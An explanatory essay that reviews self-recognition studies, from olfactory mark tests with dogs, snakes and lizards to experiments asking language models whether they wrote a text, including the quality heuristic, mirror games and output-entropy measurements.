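A positive value would be much better evidence of self-recognition than anyone now has for dogs, but one rival explanation would remain. A dog's own smell is with it all the time, while its housemate's is not. If dogs react more strongly to a change in a smell the better they know it, the contrast would be positive without any self-recognition. Including a stranger's urine helps test this explanation. Suppose the mark adds 3 seconds of sniffing to the dog's own urine, 2 to its housemate's and 1 to a stranger's. Interest then rises with familiarity, and the dog's own odour may simply be the most familiar. If the mark adds 3 seconds to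 its own urine and 1 to each of the others, familiarity is a less plausible explanation, because the housemate's urine is more familiar than the stranger's but gets no more extra sniffing. An experimenter who compared the dog's own marked urine only with a stranger's would learn less, because three of the four rival explanations already predict that a mark should matter more on the dog's own urine than on a stranger's.

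The experiment would also have to be larger than Horowitz's. If the four sniffing times vary independently and by the same amount, the contrast has twice the variance of a difference between two tins, so detecting an effect of the same size would require about twice as many dogs. Every dog would also need a housemate, and only 13 of the 36 dogs in Experiment 1 provided usable data on a housemate's urine.

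### Gallup and Anderson's objections

Gordon Gallup and James Anderson criticised the study in their 2018 paper *The "olfactory mirror" and other recent attempts to demonstrate self-recognition*. Cazzolla Gatti quotes the paper's two main objections at length in his commentary and says he generally agrees with them.

One objection is that the study did not control for how dogs respond to a change in any familiar odour. Gallup and Anderson point out that many species habituate to a familiar stimulus and respond again when it changes, and that dogs might do the same for a comparable change in the odour of a companion dog or an owner. Gallup had made the same point to a reporter when the study came out, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Study finds dogs recognize themselves based on smell, not sight*. The objection is correct, and the anise experiment does not answer it. Horowitz's later T-shirt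 experiment does not answer it either, because she replaced the owner's odour with a stranger's instead of altering it. The newspaper reported that she planned tests with the scents of familiar dogs and modified versions of them, but she does not appear to have published any.

Cazzolla Gatti replied that he had already run this control in 2016, because his four dogs had known one another for at least three years and still sniffed each other's urine for longer than their own. His experiment did not include the control, because Gallup and Anderson asked what happens when a familiar odour changes, and he did not change any of the odours. His result is evidence that dogs treat their own urine differently from a companion's, but it does not show how they would treat either one with anise in it.

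Gallup and Anderson's other objection is that dogs able to identify the source of the odour should have tried to smell themselves after sampling their marked urine. They would accept such behaviour as the olfactory equivalent of passing the mark test, and they suggest that the olfactory test may in principle be "logically more compelling than Horowitz realizes". Gallup applies the same standard to other species. He told the Star-Advertiser that a definitive test requires the animal to identify the source and refer to it, as a chimpanzee does by touching its face. He doubts the dolphin results because dolphins can only twist around to look.

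Horowitz partly anticipated this in her 2017 paper. She wrote that no species has had to change its appearance to pass a mark test, since exploring the mark is enough, and she left open whether a test of self-awareness should demand more. That is true, but Gallup and Anderson wanted the dogs only to investigate their own bodies, as the chimpanzees did when they touched their brows, and not to remove the anise.

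Freiburger and colleagues, who ran the snake experiment, give a better answer, which is that an animal trying to find out what has changed, rather than get rid of it, should examine the sample, because that is where the change is. The scent an animal leaves behind may also differ from its body scent, so sniffing itself might not tell it anything. These are good reasons not to treat the absence of self-sniffing as evidence against self-recognition in the dogs. But they don't make longer sniffing evidence for it, and a dog can check the source of its urine more easily than most animals can.

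It is also unclear whether the dogs sniffed themselves. Horowitz noted any distinctive behaviour during the trials, and reported signs of disgust but no self-sniffing. Between trials the dogs had one to three minutes to rest or wander around, and she does not describe what they did then. A researcher could easily find out by filming the dogs for a few minutes after each sample and comparing how often they sniffed themselves after Self-Modified and after Family-Modified.

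Cazzolla Gatti says that when he released all four dogs together among the containers, they repeatedly sniffed the containers and one another's hindquarters, "sometimes stopping to sniff themselves". Dogs sniff themselves anyway, and he gives no count of how often these four did so without the containers. None of the urine was marked, and he concedes that the dogs' sniffing of one another's bodies is difficult to interpret.

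### How later animal studies handled the controls

The garter snake data come closest to providing the missing contrast. The table gives the Bayes factors that Freiburger and colleagues reported, which measure how strongly the data favour a difference over no difference. A factor of 1 favours neither, and a factor below 1 favours no difference.

| Garter snake comparison | Long tongue-flicks | Time nearby |
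|---|---|---|
| Own marked and own plain | 875 | 0.24 |
| Own marked and mark alone | 354 | 0.36 |
| Own marked and familiar marked | 156 | 0.24 |
| Familiar plain and own plain | 2.02 | 0.75 |
| Familiar marked and familiar plain | 0.87 | 0.38 |

In the first three comparisons, the snakes directed more long flicks at their own marked scent. The third is the important one because it counts against most of the rival explanations. Both pads carried olive oil, so interest in the oil cannot explain the preference. Both were mixtures, so the snakes were not just investigating the more complicated smell. Both were also altered versions of a scent the snakes knew, so a change to a familiar scent cannot explain the preference either.

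The last comparison's factor of 0.87 is so close to 1 that it is barely evidence either way, so the study does not establish that the snakes ignored oil on a familiar snake's scent. However, the contrast can be rearranged as (own marked − familiar marked) + (familiar plain − own plain). There is very strong evidence that the first bracket is positive and weak evidence that the second is too. The brackets cannot simply be added, because the researchers tested these pairs in separate trials and analysed the share of flicks at each pad, but together they suggest a positive contrast.

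The "familiar" snake lived in the same room as the subject, and the two had met in earlier experiments. Freiburger and colleagues argue that the snakes should have been about equally habituated to both marked scents, but a snake must know its own scent better than a familiar snake's. The researchers did not test a stranger's scent, which might have shown whether interest rises steadily with familiarity, and they list this as a limitation.

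The effect also depends on the choice of measure. For the time spent near each pad, the data favoured no difference between the two marked scents by about four to one. If the researchers had relied on time alone, they would have reported that garter snakes fail the test. They note that garter snakes are known to use longer flicks when exploring, which is a reason to trust that measure over the others. A replication that named long flicks as the outcome in advance would be more convincing.

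Studies without a marked scent are harder to interpret, partly because researchers have treated opposite results as signs of self-recognition. Freiburger and colleagues cite one experiment in which garter snakes flicked their tongues more at another snake's scent than at their own, and another in which males did so more at their own. Both results show that the snakes could tell the scents apart. In National Geographic's *Can snakes recognize themselves*, Gordon Burghardt, who led the second experiment, calls his result a demonstration of self-recognition. His experiment controlled for diet but not for familiarity.

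The same problem affects searches for self-directed behaviour. Szabo and Ringler found that female tokay geckos flicked their tongues at the floor of their enclosure most often after smelling an unfamiliar gecko, less often after plain water, and least often after their own scent. (The males flicked their tongues only three times in the whole experiment.) Szabo and Ringler think the females were comparing what they had smelled with their own scent on the floor, but admit they may only have been cleansing their palate. They also describe a 1992 study by Alberts in which male desert iguanas flicked their tongues at their own scent glands after smelling their own secretions, but not after smelling a stranger's. The iguanas came closer than any of the dogs to what Gallup and Anderson asked for. But if an animal can pass by checking itself after smelling either its own scent or a stranger's, the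 test is too easy.

Szabo and Ringler rule out simple novelty as the explanation, since peppermint oil drew fewer tongue flicks than the scent of geckos. They acknowledge gaps in their study and suggest testing the geckos in a clean enclosure to check for habituation, familiarising them with another gecko's odour before comparing it with their own, and adding a mark to their own odour. Familiarising the animals with another's odour would also improve the dog experiment. A researcher could expose dogs to one other dog's urine every day for weeks, to narrow the difference in familiarity between that urine and their own.

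Some researchers have instead treated dishabituation as the test. *How to maintain underground social relationships* (2020) presented each worm lizard with its own scent three times and then with a stranger's, and proposed that an increase in tongue-flicking would indicate self-recognition. This increase would show that the animal could tell the two scents apart, but a worm lizard habituated to a neighbour's scent might also flick its tongue more at a stranger's.

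The scent-rolling that Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues observed in wolves involves more of the body than sniffing does. But wolves also roll in carrion and other strong-smelling things, so rolling would be informative only if they did it more on their own marked scent than on a packmate's. The study had only four wolves, living as two pairs, so even a clear preference would be hard to generalise.

Khvatov's 2026 framework grades the evidence in these disputes. Strong evidence requires his full list of contrasts and controls. Evidence is suggestive if the animal distinguishes its own signal from others' under limited controls, and insufficient if habituation or ordinary discrimination explains the result. A result counts against self-recognition if the animal responds no differently to its own modified signal than to another animal's modified signal. By these standards, Horowitz's result is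 suggestive at best. The garter snake result is better, but it lacks the comparison with an unfamiliar animal that Khvatov also requires.

Khvatov's list requires a modified signal from another animal but does not specify whether the subject should know that animal. A researcher could meet this requirement with a stranger's modified odour, but could not then distinguish self-recognition from a response to changes in familiar smells.

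### An odour that comes from oneself

A dog could pass with every control in place without becoming the object of its own attention, which Gallup requires for self-awareness. Horowitz makes a more modest claim. She told the Star-Advertiser that her test is not "precisely parallel" to the mirror test, but that both show "selective sensory investigation of something that comes from yourself, but is changed". She likewise cautions in her paper that one's odour is not the same thing as one's "self".

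Bekoff distinguishes "mine-ness" from "I-ness". A dog has a sense of mine-ness if it treats some things as belonging to it, such as its bed or a patch of yellow snow. I-ness would involve some awareness of being the individual they belong to. A positive contrast would support mine-ness, because it would show that a change to the dog's own odour matters to it in a way that a change to its housemate's does not. It could not show I-ness, because a dog might be just as bothered by anise on its bed.

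Cazzolla Gatti thinks that age can separate self-recognition from a sense of "mine". He argues that puppies are already devoted to their own toys and baskets, so if the difference between how long dogs sniff their own urine and others' grows with age, something other than a sense of "mine" must be developing. But older dogs have also had more years to get used to their own smell, and habituation would produce the same trend.

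Freiburger and colleagues see less difference between smell and mirrors. On what they call a minimalist view, an animal in front of a mirror already distinguishes itself from other things, and learns to extend that distinction to an image outside its body. A snake or dog may do the same with a scent it has left behind. They avoid attributing self-awareness to snakes, and do not think that mirror tests demonstrate it either. But a mirror image moves whenever the animal moves, so the animal can test whether the image is its own. A dog cannot test urine in a tin this way, because the urine stays the same whatever the dog does. The dog could only compare the smell with its memory or with the smell of its own body.

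## Asking a language model whether it wrote a text

Horowitz timed sniffs because dogs cannot say whose urine they are smelling. Language models can answer questions, so most researchers who study self-recognition in models ask the model whether it wrote a given text.

A language model asked whether it wrote a text usually has no record of writing it. Researchers collect its text in one conversation and present it in another, and nothing carries over between the two. "Self" in these experiments therefore means the same model, even in a different conversation. The model has to judge whether the text sounds like its own writing.

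### Scoring the answers

In the pairwise format, the model receives two responses to the same request, one it wrote and one from a different model or a person, and picks one as its own. In the individual format, the model receives one response and classifies it as its own or not.

When shown two texts, models often choose one because of its position. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that swapping the order of two texts changed which text GPT-4 chose 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Researchers therefore present every pair in both orders, so a model that always picks the first text scores exactly 50%.

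A different problem with the individual format is that some models nearly always answer no. Suppose ten models write 100 texts each, and one of the ten is asked whether it wrote each of the 1,000 texts. Only 100 are its own, so it can score 90% by always answering no.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging how often the model is right about its own texts and how often it is right about everyone else's.

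| Invented model | Right about its own 100 | Right about the other 900 | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 0 | 900 | 90% | 50% |
| Always says yes | 100 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Has some ability | 60 | 630 | 69% | 65% |

Plain accuracy ranks the model that always says no far above the only one that can tell the texts apart. Balanced accuracy can also be written as

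½ + ½ × (share of own texts claimed − share of others' texts claimed)

As with the dogs' sniffing times, the subtraction removes the effect of a general tendency to say yes, which raises both shares.

### Recognition or good taste: the dispute of 2024

Panickssery and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2, all released by 2023, on summaries of news articles. They took 1,000 articles from each of two datasets that included summaries written by people, and standardised the punctuation and capital letters so that these would not reveal the author. In the pairwise format, all three models did better than chance, and GPT-4 picked its own summary 73.5% of the time.

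Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles raised their accuracy at recognising their own summaries above 90%. The summaries must therefore contain enough clues to identify their author, even though the models made little use of them before fine-tuning. The more accurately a model recognised its own summaries, the more it rated them above other summaries, a bias called self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition caused the bias.

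Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models claimed as their own whichever summary they judged better. All three were best at telling their own summaries from those written by people, and their preference for their own was also strongest in that comparison. Llama 2, the weakest model, could not tell its summaries from GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's. This explanation fits less well with the finding that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from Llama 2's no more easily than from GPT-3.5's, though Llama 2's were presumably worse.

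Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found much stronger evidence for the simpler explanation. They borrowed the idea of a security question, such as the name of one's kindergarten teacher, and had ten models write questions whose answers would help each model recognise itself. The models were current in early 2024 and included Claude 3, Llama 3, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. All ten answered the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers discarded answers that named a model or its maker, then asked each model to pick its own answer from two, three or five options.

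Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 both usually chose Opus's answer as their own. Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. If both models had recognised their own writing, both would have scored above 50%.

The same pattern held across the panel. Weaker models picked the answers of stronger ones as their own, in an order that resembled public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The results were similar overall when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this is because models are trained to produce the answers people like best, which may lead them to treat "mine" and "best" as the same thing.

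Some models had recognisable habits. Llama 3 70B tended to begin by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus by half-refusing ("As an AI system, I cannot help with that") before answering. With answers limited to 100 words, Opus picked its own answer 82% of the time when it had such an opening and 62% when it had neither an opening nor a refusal. Habits are a good way to identify an author, so it is unclear why relying on them should count against self-recognition. But a model that succeeds only when its answer starts with a stock phrase has a narrow ability, and Davidson and colleagues found no model that recognised itself consistently.

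### Ten newer models that rarely say yes

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, put the same question to ten models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, which included stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. The models then judged all the texts one at a time, in the same proportions as in the example above.

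Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Bai and colleagues point out that both are below the 90% a model would get by always saying no. Scoring below 90% isn't good evidence that the models can't recognise their own text, because the third model in the table also does so.

They also report F1 scores, which combine the share of its own texts that a model claimed with the share of its claims that were correct. All ten models scored below 30%. The third model in the table would score 28%, so a low F1 score does not rule out moderate ability either.

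The results were clearer in a harder task, in which the researchers gave each model a list of all ten and asked which had written each text. The models were right 10.3% of the time at one length and 10.9% at the other, compared with 10% for random guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their guesses on short texts and 97.7% on long ones, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. Only five of the ten models ever named themselves on the short texts, and only four did on the long ones. Their written reasoning often linked good writing with GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini, which looks like the pattern Davidson and colleagues found.

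However, this task requires more than self-recognition, because a model also has to identify its own name. GPT-5's answers sometimes rejected "gpt-5" as a fake on the grounds that OpenAI had not released it yet. When asked "Who are you?", GLM-4.5 answered "Claude" half the time. The other nine models always gave the right model family, which Bai and colleagues think should have been enough for the task in most cases.

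The answers also depend on how readily a model claims authorship. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never answered yes, and GPT-5's explanation in one case was that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". A model could follow that policy even if it could tell fairly well who wrote the text. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models not to claim their own text, to avoid making them seem self-conscious.

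Panickssery and colleagues partly solved this problem by measuring the probability a model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of counting its final answers. GPT-4 very rarely claimed a summary as its own, but by this measure it was the only one of their three models that could distinguish authors in the individual format. A model that doesn't answer "yes" may contain more information about who wrote a text than these probabilities show, since *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) separated models' own summaries from human ones using only the activity inside the network.

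### Twenty-one models and the quality heuristic

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, investigated why these studies disagreed. They tested 21 models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The newest models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from 2025. The models responded to 250 requests of four kinds: summaries of how-to articles, ordinary chatbot requests, sensitive questions (such as how to fake a bank statement) and programming problems.

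The researchers used both the pairwise and the individual format, and scored the individual one by balanced accuracy. They also varied where the text appeared. In one version, the user quoted the responses and said that the model had written one of them "in another conversation". In the other, the responses appeared under the assistant label, as if the model had just given them, and the user then said that another model's text might have replaced one.

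Pairwise accuracy varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.1 without reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 80% or more on all four kinds of text, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below 50% on several kinds. Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so these two models were using some cue that led them to pick other models' text as their own.

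In the individual format, most models were much closer to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to eighth, and Qwen 3.0 80B from third to twelfth. GPT 4.1 did well in both formats, and Claude Opus 4.1 still did well on everything except code.

Putting the text under the assistant label did not help the model choose between the two candidates, because both appeared under that label. The label might have been expected to help because *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models recognise their output by checking it against what they had intended to say.

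Quality misled the models, which tended to claim text as their own when it seemed good. St. Amand and colleagues call this tendency the quality heuristic. They used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, as an outside measure of quality. Models scored close to 100% against writers with much lower ratings and below 50% against writers with higher ones. In the pairwise format with quoted text, the average model scored about 60% against an equally rated writer. Its score rose by 15 percentage points for every 100 points the other writer was rated below it, and fell by the same amount for every 100 points above.

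The researchers also asked the models which response was better, using almost the same wording as the authorship question. In the pairwise format, the models' answers about quality correlated closely with their answers about authorship. R², the share of variation in one measure explained by a linear fit to the other, was between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the kind of text. In the individual format it ranged from 0.04 to 0.75, but scores in that format were so close to chance that a strong correlation would have been hard to detect.

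This correlation does not establish the direction of causation. A model might claim a text as its own because it rates the text highly, or, as Panickssery and colleagues proposed, rate the text highly because it recognises it as its own. But recognition cannot explain why a model would claim a stronger model's text more often than its own, so the quality heuristic must account for at least part of the correlation.

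### What remains when quality is matched

Differences in rating explained only 23–34% of the variation in each model's accuracy. St. Amand and colleagues therefore estimated each model's accuracy against a writer with the same rating, so that a difference in rating could not influence its choice. The table counts a model run with and without reasoning as two models.

| Format | Placement | Models above 50% | Clearly above 50% | Average accuracy |
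|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Quoted by the user | 21 of 23 | 17 | 59.9% |
| Pairwise | Under the assistant label | 12 of 12 | 9 | 59.8% |
| Individual | Quoted by the user | 19 of 23 | 19 | 54.0% |
| Individual | Under the assistant label | 8 of 12 | 8 | 51.6% |

"Clearly" means that the estimate's whole 95% interval was above 50%. Some models were well above the average with quoted text, with estimated pairwise accuracies of 78% for Qwen 3.0 80B, 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% for Claude Opus 4.1. This is the best evidence that models can recognise their own text by something other than its quality, although the effect is small for most of them and nearly disappears in the last row.

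It is still not conclusive, because Arena ratings reflect what people like on average, and a model's preferences may differ. The training that shapes how a model writes also shapes which writing it rates highly, so it may prefer its own text to an equally rated rival's even if it cannot tell who wrote either. A better test would use only pairs in which the model rates the other text higher. If it still identified its own text correctly more than half the time, the quality heuristic could not explain this. St. Amand and colleagues asked models about both quality and authorship, so the data for this test probably exist already.

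They also ran a more direct check using only pairs of models within 20 rating points of each other. Some models remained above chance, but few pairs were left, and many of those paired models from the same developer. They did not control for length either, which a model can use to identify an author without any subtle sense of style, for example in computer code.

Another experiment in the same study shows that the answer "mine" may mean little. The researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by a different model, Qwen 3.0 30B. When GPT-OSS 20B then ranked models' answers to 805 instructions, it placed Qwen's answers 1.14 ranks higher on average than it had before the training. Training Qwen to claim the text of a larger GPT-OSS model had a similar but weaker effect. So a model can learn to call almost any style its own, and its preferences will shift towards that style. Models without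 this training may also have learned to attach "mine" to a particular style, which in their case happens to be their own.

### Why the earlier studies disagreed

These results explain most of the earlier conflict. Panickssery and colleagues' best result came from GPT-4, whose text was compared with text by people and two weaker models. Davidson and colleagues compared every model with every other, so the weaker models' text was often paired with text by stronger ones, and the weaker models often scored below chance. Bai and colleagues used the individual format, which gives lower scores, and a ten-way choice, which is even harder.

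| Study | Newest models tested | What the model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | GPT-4, Llama 2 (2023) | Pick its summary from two, or judge one | GPT-4 is right 73.5% of the time in pairs |
| Davidson and colleagues | Claude 3, Llama 3 (2024) | Pick its answer from two, three or five | Models pick the "best" answer |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-5, Grok 4 (2025) | Judge one text, or name its author from ten | Naming is close to chance |
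| St. Amand and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Pick from two or judge one, with the text in two positions | Accuracy depends on format, task and rival |

The studies disagree more about what to call the models' behaviour than about the behaviour itself. A model that scores 88% against a weak writer and 30% against a strong one has not shown self-recognition in either case, but a researcher who tested it only against the weak writer might easily think it had.

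### The Mirror-Window Game

A finished text, like urine in a tin, stays the same whatever its author does, whereas a mirror image changes as the animal moves. *A Mirror Test For LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a game that gives the model some control over its reflection. It discusses models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the models released since.

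On each turn the model produces one word or symbol. The experimenters show this word or symbol next to one from another source, which they call the window, and label the two "Source 1" and "Source 2". Both appear under the assistant label, so the model can't use that label to tell which is its own. The model has up to 20 turns and one chance to say which source it is.

The model has no record of which word it chose on earlier turns. A chimpanzee that raises its arm in front of a mirror knows that it has done so, but this model is given only two lists of words. It could identify its own list by producing something unmistakable, such as its own name, or by spelling out a message over several turns, such as "I'm", "the", "mirror". This demands more than Gallup's test, because the chimpanzees did not have to plan a signal to themselves.

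Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on almost always won the easier versions, but by a different method. In one game it faced a list of words that Opus had produced outside the game. One source had "Kaleidoscope", "Luminescence" and "Iridescent", and the other had "Cascade", "Harmony" and "Mosaic". Opus reasoned that it tended to choose longer and more ornate words, and guessed correctly.

The experimenters then made the window harder to distinguish:

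- When the window used words from Opus's earlier games, Opus noticed that the sequence lacked coherence. Without reasoning, it did far worse at this stage.
- When another model chose words to match the style of the game, Opus with reasoning still won.
- When the window copied Opus's own words with a delay of one to three turns, and another model filled in the latest words in a similar style, Opus fell to chance.

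The last version removes nearly all clues from style and coherence, but a deliberate signal would still have worked on the most recent turns. In one such game, Opus produced "Testing" and "Mirror", reasoned that only a player in the game would choose those words, and won. But Opus produced odd, marker-like words in fewer than 10% of its games, and they did not reliably improve its accuracy.

GPT 5.4, by contrast, produced strange tokens such as "zyzzyva" and "zxqv9" in more than 70% of games, apparently as markers, and then failed to recognise them. In one game it produced "sesquipedalian", "defenestration" and "zymoglyph", judged them too showy to be its own, and chose the other source. No model tried to spell out a message.

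The post concludes that even the best models fail, which is fair if passing requires a deliberate signal. But Opus did succeed in the easier versions. It described its own style accurately enough to pick it out from a similar one, without comparing the quality of two answers to a question. It is hard to say whether that is self-recognition or a good guess about what Claude models sound like, and a human reader who knew Claude's style might have won the same games.

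Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, built a test closer to Gallup's mark test. A model wrote a story, the same model or a different one changed part of it, and the first model had to find the change. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance. But a reader can notice a change of style in anybody's story, so a model could find the edit without knowing that it wrote the rest.

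### Mirrors for models that can see

Some models accept images as well as text, so researchers can test them with a simulated mirror. In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) placed eight such models in a virtual room. Each model controlled a body whose colour it could see only in an unlabelled mirror, and had to move it to the cube of the same colour.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 90.5% of trials. But it also did so in 52.4% of trials after the researchers removed the mirror, when it could not see its colour. It must have been guessing or using some unintended clue, so the first figure overstates how well it used the mirror. These percentages probably represent 19 and 11 successes, out of only 21 trials each.

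When the researchers left the mirror in place but falsely told Sonnet that it was a different colour, its success rate dropped to 14.3%. Sonnet looked in the mirror in every trial but usually failed to act on what it saw. GPT 5.1 had the highest success rate after being given the false statement, at 52.4%.

Weaker models often looked in the mirror but could not use it. Ministral 3 14B saw its reflection in 86% of ordinary trials but chose the right cube in only 10%. Looking is therefore poor evidence of recognition, as it was with the tamarins. What a model says about its colour is also poor evidence, because Sonnet still stated its colour in every trial without a mirror.

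In *MirrorBench*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a task closer to the original mark test. Each model had to use a mirror to find a mark on its simulated body and steer a hand to it. People succeeded in every trial. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 17%, and random movements succeeded in 1.5%. The models did poorly even when the instructions mentioned the mirror and explained how to reason about it, so judging distances and steering the hand probably account for much of the difficulty.

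## Surprise and output entropy as a measure of recognition

The closest equivalent of sniffing time in a language model is the set of probabilities it computes as it reads. An experimenter can calculate surprise and output entropy from them without asking the model who wrote the text. A habit of never claiming text, like GPT-5's, or of choosing the first of two options does not affect either measure.

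Surprise is an imperfect analogue of sniffing time. A dog chooses how long to sniff, so a long sniff shows interest. A model does about the same amount of computation for each token, so it cannot skip a dull passage or linger over an odd one. This means it cannot fail the test by avoiding the text, as gorillas may fail the mirror test by looking away. But high surprise shows only that the model gave a token a low probability, not that it would have investigated further if it could.

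### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argued for measuring a model's probabilities directly instead of asking the model about them. In one of their examples, a sentence begins "The keys to the cabinet", and a researcher can either compare the probabilities the model gives to "are" and "is" as the next word or ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

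Hu and Levy gave six models four tasks. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between two possible words (such as "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the"), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. Measuring the probabilities the models assigned nearly always worked at least as well as asking them for an answer. The two methods agreed less as the task and the question differed more from plain next-word prediction. When asked, the models were more accurate when comparing two sentences than when judging one at a time. St. Amand and colleagues found the same for authorship.

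Hu and Levy concluded that a model may have information that is missing from its answers to direct questions. By the same reasoning, a model whose answers to "Did you write this?" are near chance may still process its own text differently from other text.

Their models were small or are now old, the newest being from the GPT-3.5 series. In a follow-up, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. On grammar, for models below 70 billion parameters, measuring probabilities was more accurate than asking the model, but asking was more accurate for the larger ones.

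The two methods still agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Song and colleagues also found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point. If this also holds for questions about authorship, a model that says "I wrote this" is not simply reporting its own low surprise at the text.

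A model's token probabilities depend on the task given in the prompt, which complicates measurement. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, had Llama 3.1 8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then fed each poem back to the model after a different prompt and compared the new probability of each token with the original one. The probabilities changed by about 0.019 on average when the new prompt was another request to write the poem, and by 0.035 when it was a request for a rating or an opinion of the poem. Four other models showed the same pattern, and in all of them the difference was largest at the start of the poem.

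If an experimenter presented a model's own text as its reply and another model's text as a document to rate, the results would reflect the framing as well as the authorship, so both texts need to follow the same prompt.

### Why a text surprises its author least

Surprise has a further drawback as a test of recognition. Suppose two simple models choose between the same two words at every step. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and model B gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Each model writes a long text by drawing words with those probabilities, then reads both texts. Their average surprise, in nats, is as follows.

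| | Read by A | Read by B |
|---|---|---|
| Text by A | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Text by B | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Each text is less surprising to the model that wrote it than to the other model. This is true of any two models that write by sampling words from their own probabilities. If the writer gives each word a probability q and the reader gives it p, the reader's average surprise is −Σ q ln p, which is smallest when p equals q. A researcher could use this to work out which model wrote a text, but neither A nor B recognises anything, because they have no memory and give the same probabilities whatever they have just read.

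Output entropy has no such built-in bias. A's entropy is 0.61 and B's is 0.67 at every step, whichever text they are reading. If a real model has lower entropy while reading its own text, the words already read must have made it more confident about what comes next. Entropy is therefore the more informative measure, and the one Asvin G. and Lindsey used.

### Five models reading one another's answers

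Asvin G. and Lindsey put 20 questions, such as "What causes thunder and lightning?", to post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B. They then gave each model all five sets of answers under the assistant label and averaged its output entropy over the tokens. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers.

One model writing unusually predictable answers cannot explain why each reader had its lowest entropy on its own text, since that model's answers would then have given all five readers their lowest entropy. If each reader's lowest value had fallen on one of the five sets at random, the chance of all five falling on their own would be 1 in 3,125. Each model's text is "self" for one reader and "other" for four, so the design controls for differences between sources better than Horowitz's first experiment, in which the same dog supplied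 the stranger's urine for every dog tested.

The researchers also gave Llama the answers under the user label and with no labels. Its entropy was still lowest on its own answers, but the gap was largest under the assistant label.

The base version of Llama showed no such gap when it read the same texts, which confirms that Llama's answers are not simply easier to predict. But the post-trained version had written the "self" answers, so the result does not show whether a base model responds differently to text it wrote itself.

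A second experiment fills this gap using OLMo 3 32B, which is available at several stages of its training. Asvin G. and Lindsey had each version read its own text and the answers of the five large models.

| Version of OLMo 3 32B | Entropy on its own text, under the assistant label | Entropy on its own text, under the user label or no label |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same as on others' | About the same as on others' |
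| After training on example answers | Lower | Higher |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower, by a little more | Lower, by clearly more |

The effect's early appearance does not fit easily with the researchers' theory that a model gains from recognising its words once they become context for later ones. They describe the first two kinds of post-training as off-policy, so the effect was present before the model had practised on its own output.

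They acknowledge that this is surprising and suggest another possibility. Post-training may make a model more confident in assistant replies, so its replies contain more low-surprise tokens, which make it more confident still. In that case, the low entropy would be a side effect of training on replies rather than a skill the model acquired because it was useful.

The effect also grows with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. However, each size class had only two or three models, and all of them were compared with the same five large models. A small model's own answers are probably worse than the large models' answers, and this difference in quality may account for part of the trend.

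These differences are much smaller than some others reported in the paper. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages, but those texts also differ in format and subject. According to the abstract, entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text "across model families and size classes". That ratio is hard to reconcile with a gap near zero in the smallest models, and it probably includes the effect of the chat format.

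To test whether the models were responding only to the usual style of an AI assistant, the researchers told all five to write and read as a pirate, and then as a scientist. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on the default style, because all the texts in each test were written in the same persona and only the author differed.

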